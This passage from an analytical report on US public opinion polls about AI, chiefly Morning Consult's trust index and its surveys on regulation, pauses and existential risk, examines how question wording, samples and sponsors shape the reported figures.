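The most likely explanation is that the group figures cover a different set of brands. The report lists the ten brands in the index but not those behind the group figures, and Morning Consult tracks dozens. Adding ChatGPT alone would raise the index average only to about 9.4, so the group figures would have to include other well-trusted products too. Morning Consult may instead have pooled all the answers, which would give more weight to brands with more interviews. Either way, a group's score should be compared with 11.7, the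 figure for all respondents. Women's score of 8.7 is close to the index average but three points below that figure.

Results by age are contradictory. When asked about AI in general, 48% of adults aged 65 and over say they do not trust it at all, about double the rate among millennials. But Generation Z has the lowest net trust in AI brands, at 4.1, compared with 9.3 for baby boomers and 17.7 for millennials. This may be partly because older people who dislike AI have no opinion of most AI brands. The results for ChatGPT fit this explanation, because most people know the brand and adults aged 65 and over trust it least (10.3), just below those aged 18 to 29 (12.9).

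HomePage News (2026) reported that 94% of the brands Morning Consult tracks score lower with Generation Z. Young people also have doubts about AI itself. Pew Research Center found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans has widened. On the ten-brand index, the score among Democrats fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while the score among Republicans stayed near 18. Other surveys also found a widening gap. In the annual Axios Harris reputation poll, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Pew found that the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 60% to 53% among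 Republicans.

### Why trust fell after October 2025

Laughlin links the fall in the index to bad news in late 2025: layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. The report's only evidence is that this news appeared at about the time the index began to fall. The general trust question can't show when the change happened, because Morning Consult published only two readings.

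Morning Consult's other data give little support to the idea that alarming news drove opinion. *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of AI users who worried that too much technology can be a bad thing rose from 40% in late 2024 to 55% in late 2025. Trust in AI brands was also climbing for most of that period. Morning Consult then found that the worry eased in early 2026, when the trust index was falling. If alarming news had been driving opinion, worry and trust would probably have moved in opposite directions. This isn't a direct test, though, because the question is about technology in general and the results cover only people who use AI.

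The fall was also uneven. Trust held up among Republicans, who could read the same headlines as Democrats. Net trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points over the year to April 2026 in Britain, where people could follow much of the same news in English. It fell in Canada and Australia.

Party politics fits the decline among Democrats better, but it does not explain why their trust peaked nine months into Donald Trump's second term. The decline among Democrats also cannot account for the whole drop in the index. Even if Democrats made up 40% of the sample, their fall of about five points would lower the index by only about two points, and it lost 3.6. The daily figures for individual brands, which are available to subscribers, would allow a better test. If the headlines mattered, trust in a chatbot should have dropped soon after an incident involving it, and by more than trust in its rivals.

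### Readings since May 2026

In November 2026, Morning Consult's page for Laughlin's report still offered the May edition, and the company appears to have published no later figures for the brand index or chatbot use. Its poll with the Washington AI Network at the end of May was a separate survey. The brand index and chatbot use may both have changed since the last figures. SSRS found that weekly chatbot use rose from 52% to 65% between February and May.

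Opinion may have recovered a little by the autumn. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42% a month earlier, while 45% viewed it unfavourably, down from 51%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance could explain the rise in favourable views but probably not the fall in unfavourable ones.

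## What the surveys show about regulation and safety, and how the results are used

In April 2017 Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans 39 questions about AI and found that 71% supported national regulation and 67% supported international regulation. Yet 48% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about AI. Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge*, noted how little the two parties differed. Support for national regulation was 74% among Republicans, 73% among Democrats and 62% among independents.

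Scherer, who had written a paper on regulating AI, concluded that support was broad but shallow. Only 37% strongly supported national regulation, which he thought was too few to make it a campaign issue soon. He thought opinion could shift quickly, and suspected that people who knew more about AI were less supportive of regulating it. The 2017 results had no breakdown that could test that suspicion.

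In the same poll, 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts, contrasts this with a 2018 survey in which people ranked AI near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks. People can easily agree with an alarming statement about one risk when they aren't asked to compare it with others.

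### The April 2023 poll

In early April 2023, Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults about four "actions to regulate artificial intelligence innovation".

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause on developing advanced AI | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| An international agreement on the use of AI | 59% | 19% | 23% |
| An international agreement on the governance of AI | 58% | 18% | 24% |
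| Shared safety protocols | 65% | 13% | 21% |

Earlier in the survey, respondents read that some technology companies claimed to see signs of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task that a person can) in their products. They also read that "high-profile people in the tech industry", including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted a pause until the risks were manageable. Before reaching the question about a pause, they then considered whether existing AI could do five things, such as think independently or pose an existential threat to humans, and how much each possibility concerned them.

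The passage gave a reason for a pause and none against it, and it linked two famous people to the idea. People who had never thought about the matter might have adopted Musk's view. The party results hint at this. Democrats were 7 to 9 points more supportive than Republicans of the other three proposals, but Republicans were slightly more supportive of the pause, by 61% to 58%. That difference could be due to chance, though, and Morning Consult had no comparison group that answered without reading the passage.

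Other polls that month give a rough idea of how much wording affected support. AI Impacts lists a YouGov poll in which 69% supported a six-month pause after reading a message in favour of one. About a week later, YouGov modified its questions and found 58% support. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% after showing people arguments on both sides. Among people with an opinion, support was 84%, 72% and 67% in these three polls, compared with 73% in Morning Consult's. The Musk passage seems to have had much less effect than YouGov's first message, though the comparison is rough because Morning Consult did not say how long the pause would last.

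The 2023 crosstabs also provide a partial test of Scherer's suspicion. Among people who had heard at least something about artificial general intelligence or about AI surpassing human intelligence, 77% supported shared safety protocols, compared with 47% of everyone else. Most of the gap arose because more people in the second group had no opinion, but among those with an opinion, support was still higher in the first group, at 85% compared with 78%. Support for the pause was almost the same in both groups. Neither result suggests that familiarity made people less keen on regulation.

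Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, the newsroom's article on the poll, incorrectly reported that two in three adults had never used AI tools. The poll asked how often people had used AI applications in the past month, and 67% answered "never". That 67% would include someone who tried ChatGPT in January and then stopped using it. The crosstabs label the whole group "Not an AI User", which may have caused the mistake.

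The article also claimed that more interaction with AI leads to more concern, but there is little sign in the survey that using AI made people more worried. The article stressed that weekly users were more likely than the general public to support a pause. Its percentages are correct, and 64% of weekly users supported a pause, compared with 52% of people who had not used AI that month. But weekly users were also more likely to oppose one, and only 8% of them had no opinion, compared with 30% of non-users. Among people with an opinion, non-users were more supportive, by 75% to 69%. An apparent 11-point gap between the groups in concern about the future of AI also disappears when people without an opinion are excluded.

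### The polls with Axios

Later in 2023, Morning Consult ran polls on AI with the news outlet Axios. In August, one in three adults thought AI could not be regulated effectively, and 26% considered a new federal agency the best option (Axios, 2023). People can doubt that regulation will work without opposing it, so this result does not contradict the majorities who favored it in 2017 and April 2023.

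Axios also reported that nearly two-thirds of respondents said humans would definitely or probably lose control of AI. According to AI Impacts, the question was whether there is a threshold in AI's evolution after which humans "cannot take back control". Someone could believe that threshold exists and still expect engineers to stop before reaching it. Answers to the follow-up question support Axios's reading better. Of those who believed in the threshold, 90%, or about six in ten of all respondents, expected humans to lose control within 25 years.

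The October poll had more influence on the policy debate. Axios' *Poll* (2023) reported in its headline that AI regulation "is not a priority for Americans". Regulating the use of AI ranked 11th of the 15 possible priorities that respondents rated, far below avoiding a government shutdown and reforming health care. But 27% called it a top priority and another 33% called it important but a lower priority, so the headline would have been accurate if it had said "not a top priority". The rank also depends on which other items were listed. If Morning Consult had added five causes with more support, AI regulation would have ranked 16th even though opinions of it were the same.

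In the same poll, 78% wanted political advertisers to disclose how they used AI. Many people evidently wanted this rule without thinking that AI regulation in general was urgent.

Between the August and October polls, the share of respondents who expected AI-generated misinformation to affect the 2024 presidential election rose from 53% to 58%. Each poll had 2,203 respondents, so chance alone would explain a change of only about 3 points. Opinion probably did change, provided that the question's wording stayed the same.

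### How fast, and how dangerous

In the May 2026 survey behind the AI Trust Report, 31% agreed that AI companies "generally are moving too fast" and 20% that there is a real risk their products will end human civilisation. Laughlin concluded that fewer people worry about existential threats than about misinformation and jobs. Both percentages are far lower than those in other polls, probably because of how Morning Consult asked the questions.

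The two statements were among 16 criticisms of AI companies, and respondents also saw 16 favourable statements. The report does not include the question, but the results suggest that people picked whichever statements applied from a list. No statement got more than 39%, and the average respondent agreed with about five of the criticisms and three of the compliments. Someone choosing from such a list may pick misinformation and job losses and stop there, so leaving a statement unselected does not necessarily mean disagreeing with it.

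When polls ask directly about the pace of AI, most people say it is too fast. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 59% of registered voters thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 65% between 29 May and 1 June. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AP-NORC found 64% in the autumn, with 27% calling the pace about right and 8% too slow.

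The gap between these figures and Morning Consult's 31% is probably due mostly to the question. Morning Consult's statement was about the companies, whereas the others were about the technology or its use, and this may have lowered the figure a little. The long list probably lowered it much more. The date cannot explain much of the gap, because Fox News polled four months before Morning Consult and YouGov less than four weeks after, and both found about twice as many people who thought AI was moving too fast. The type of sample is not a convincing explanation either, because YouGov's opt-in panel and AP-NORC's probability sample gave results only a point apart.

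The differences are even larger on human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This is more than three times Morning Consult's 20%, but the 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were only somewhat concerned. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause one without selecting "a real risk".

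Morning Consult's own results support this explanation. When it asked directly in April 2023, more than three in five adults said they were concerned that AI tools pose an existential threat. That was three times the figure it got from a list in 2026 with the same kind of sample, although general distrust of AI was rising by then. The 2021 poll for Stevens Institute of Technology shows a smaller gap within a single survey. According to AI Impacts' summary, 67% were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, while 51% believed that humans would be unable to control it.

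Questions about likelihood give results closer to Morning Consult's list. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters considered human extinction from AI likely. The interviews ran from late May to early June, about four weeks after Morning Consult's. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of those who considered extinction likely were more concerned about other issues.

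Events may still account for part of Quinnipiac's 73%, since its poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. But its question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives got almost the same result as in March. An increase in concern large enough to explain the gap with Morning Consult would probably have changed that result too. No pollster asked the same survival question in both May and September, so the effects of date and wording can't be separated exactly.

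Support for a pause also depends on the options a survey offers. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many of the 56% who supported a pause in Morning Consult's 2023 survey would probably have chosen a slowdown if the survey had offered one.

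### Polls for outside groups

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, published a Morning Consult poll in November 2024. Morning Consult interviewed 4,024 people aged 13 to 70 online from 3 to 7 October. Its slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), report that 45% of respondents had used "AI digital services" in the past year, including 65% of those aged 13 to 17.

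This sample makes AI use look more common than a sample of all adults would, because it includes teenagers, who were the heaviest users, and leaves out people over 70, who rarely used AI. The question also covers a whole year and a broad category of services. If chatbot use grew at the average rate in Morning Consult's tracking survey, about 35% of adults were using chatbots that October. Both figures can be right, but a lobbyist who told Congress that "45% of Americans" used AI would be leaving out the age limits. The 45% figure also doesn't show whether users want less regulation. In April 2023, people who used AI every week were more likely than non-users to support all four of Morning Consult's proposals.

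The Washington AI Network released its poll of 1,501 adults in June 2026 and planned to feature the findings at its awards gala. It emphasized the divide between heavy users of AI and the general public. The main message came from Kyle Dropp, Morning Consult's president, who said Americans were using AI for decisions about health, money and legal matters, "but trust hasn't caught up to usage". His reading is plausible and agrees with the company's other data. But without the full results, most readers cannot tell how the questions defined a heavy user or which findings the sponsor left out.

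The phrase about trust catching up also suggests that low trust is the problem and that trust ought to rise. A group campaigning for stricter rules could describe the same numbers as people relying on a technology they have good reason to doubt. Percentages on use and trust are not enough to determine which description is better.

Stevens had a less obvious commercial interest in the answers to the polls it sponsored, although a technological university may also want attention for its expertise. Morning Consult published detailed results from these polls, including the fall in optimism about AI.

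### From a percentage to a policy argument

Other writers soon repeated Axios's "not a priority" result. The Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans* included the headline and the prediction that Congress might postpone decisions until after the 2024 election, but also the 27% and 33% figures. *Axios Survey of Americans on AI Regulation* (2023), a post on the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day, went further, suggesting that without public pressure Congress might do nothing for now and chatbots would advance rapidly into life and work.

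The blog was more careful than Axios's headline, saying only that people did not see regulation as a "top priority". The blog's prediction about Congress is less well supported, because legislators pass many laws that few voters consider urgent, and the poll had no question about whether people would object to a law on AI. The earlier polls suggest that few would have, since only 13% opposed shared safety protocols in April 2023.

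Morning Consult has also drawn political conclusions from its own figures. Laughlin calls the widening party gap in trust a "forward-looking regulatory signal", arguing that Democrats' growing scepticism strengthens the case for action on content moderation, copyright and antitrust if their party regains power. The evidence is average trust in ten AI brands, measured by a question that does not mention any law.

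The partisan divide is much smaller on questions closer to policy. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of party polarisation on AI "particularly striking". Republicans can evidently trust Gemini and still want AI to slow down. Brand trust is an indirect way to predict the parties' positions in Congress, which depend on donors and leaders as well as voters, though Laughlin may turn out to be right about them.

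Opponents of regulation could find support in the same report. Of 16 people and institutions, the federal government had the lowest net trust to use AI responsibly, at −28, well below AI companies. But this question was about using AI, and someone might distrust a government that uses AI for surveillance while wanting it to inspect the companies. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a more relevant result: 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, though this is doubt about competence rather than opposition to regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Its question didn't specify who would write the standards, so it didn't raise the issue of the government's competence.

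Morning Consult's published AI surveys are less useful on two disputes that became prominent in 2026. One is over preemption, in which Congress would override the states' AI laws. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that preemption was the "weakest-performing proposal" in a June poll of voters. The institute campaigns for caution on AI and chose the other proposals in the poll, so a pollster without a position needs to confirm the result. Morning Consult's May 2023 poll on state technology laws can't confirm it, because the laws in that poll concerned other subjects.

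The other dispute is over data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders describe as a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. In the AI Trust Report, 29% agreed that AI companies waste resources such as electricity and water. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on energy prices over five years was 13 points larger than the share expecting a positive one. A campaigner could fairly cite these results as evidence of concern about costs, but they do not show how many people would oppose a data centre near their home or who people think should pay for the power lines.
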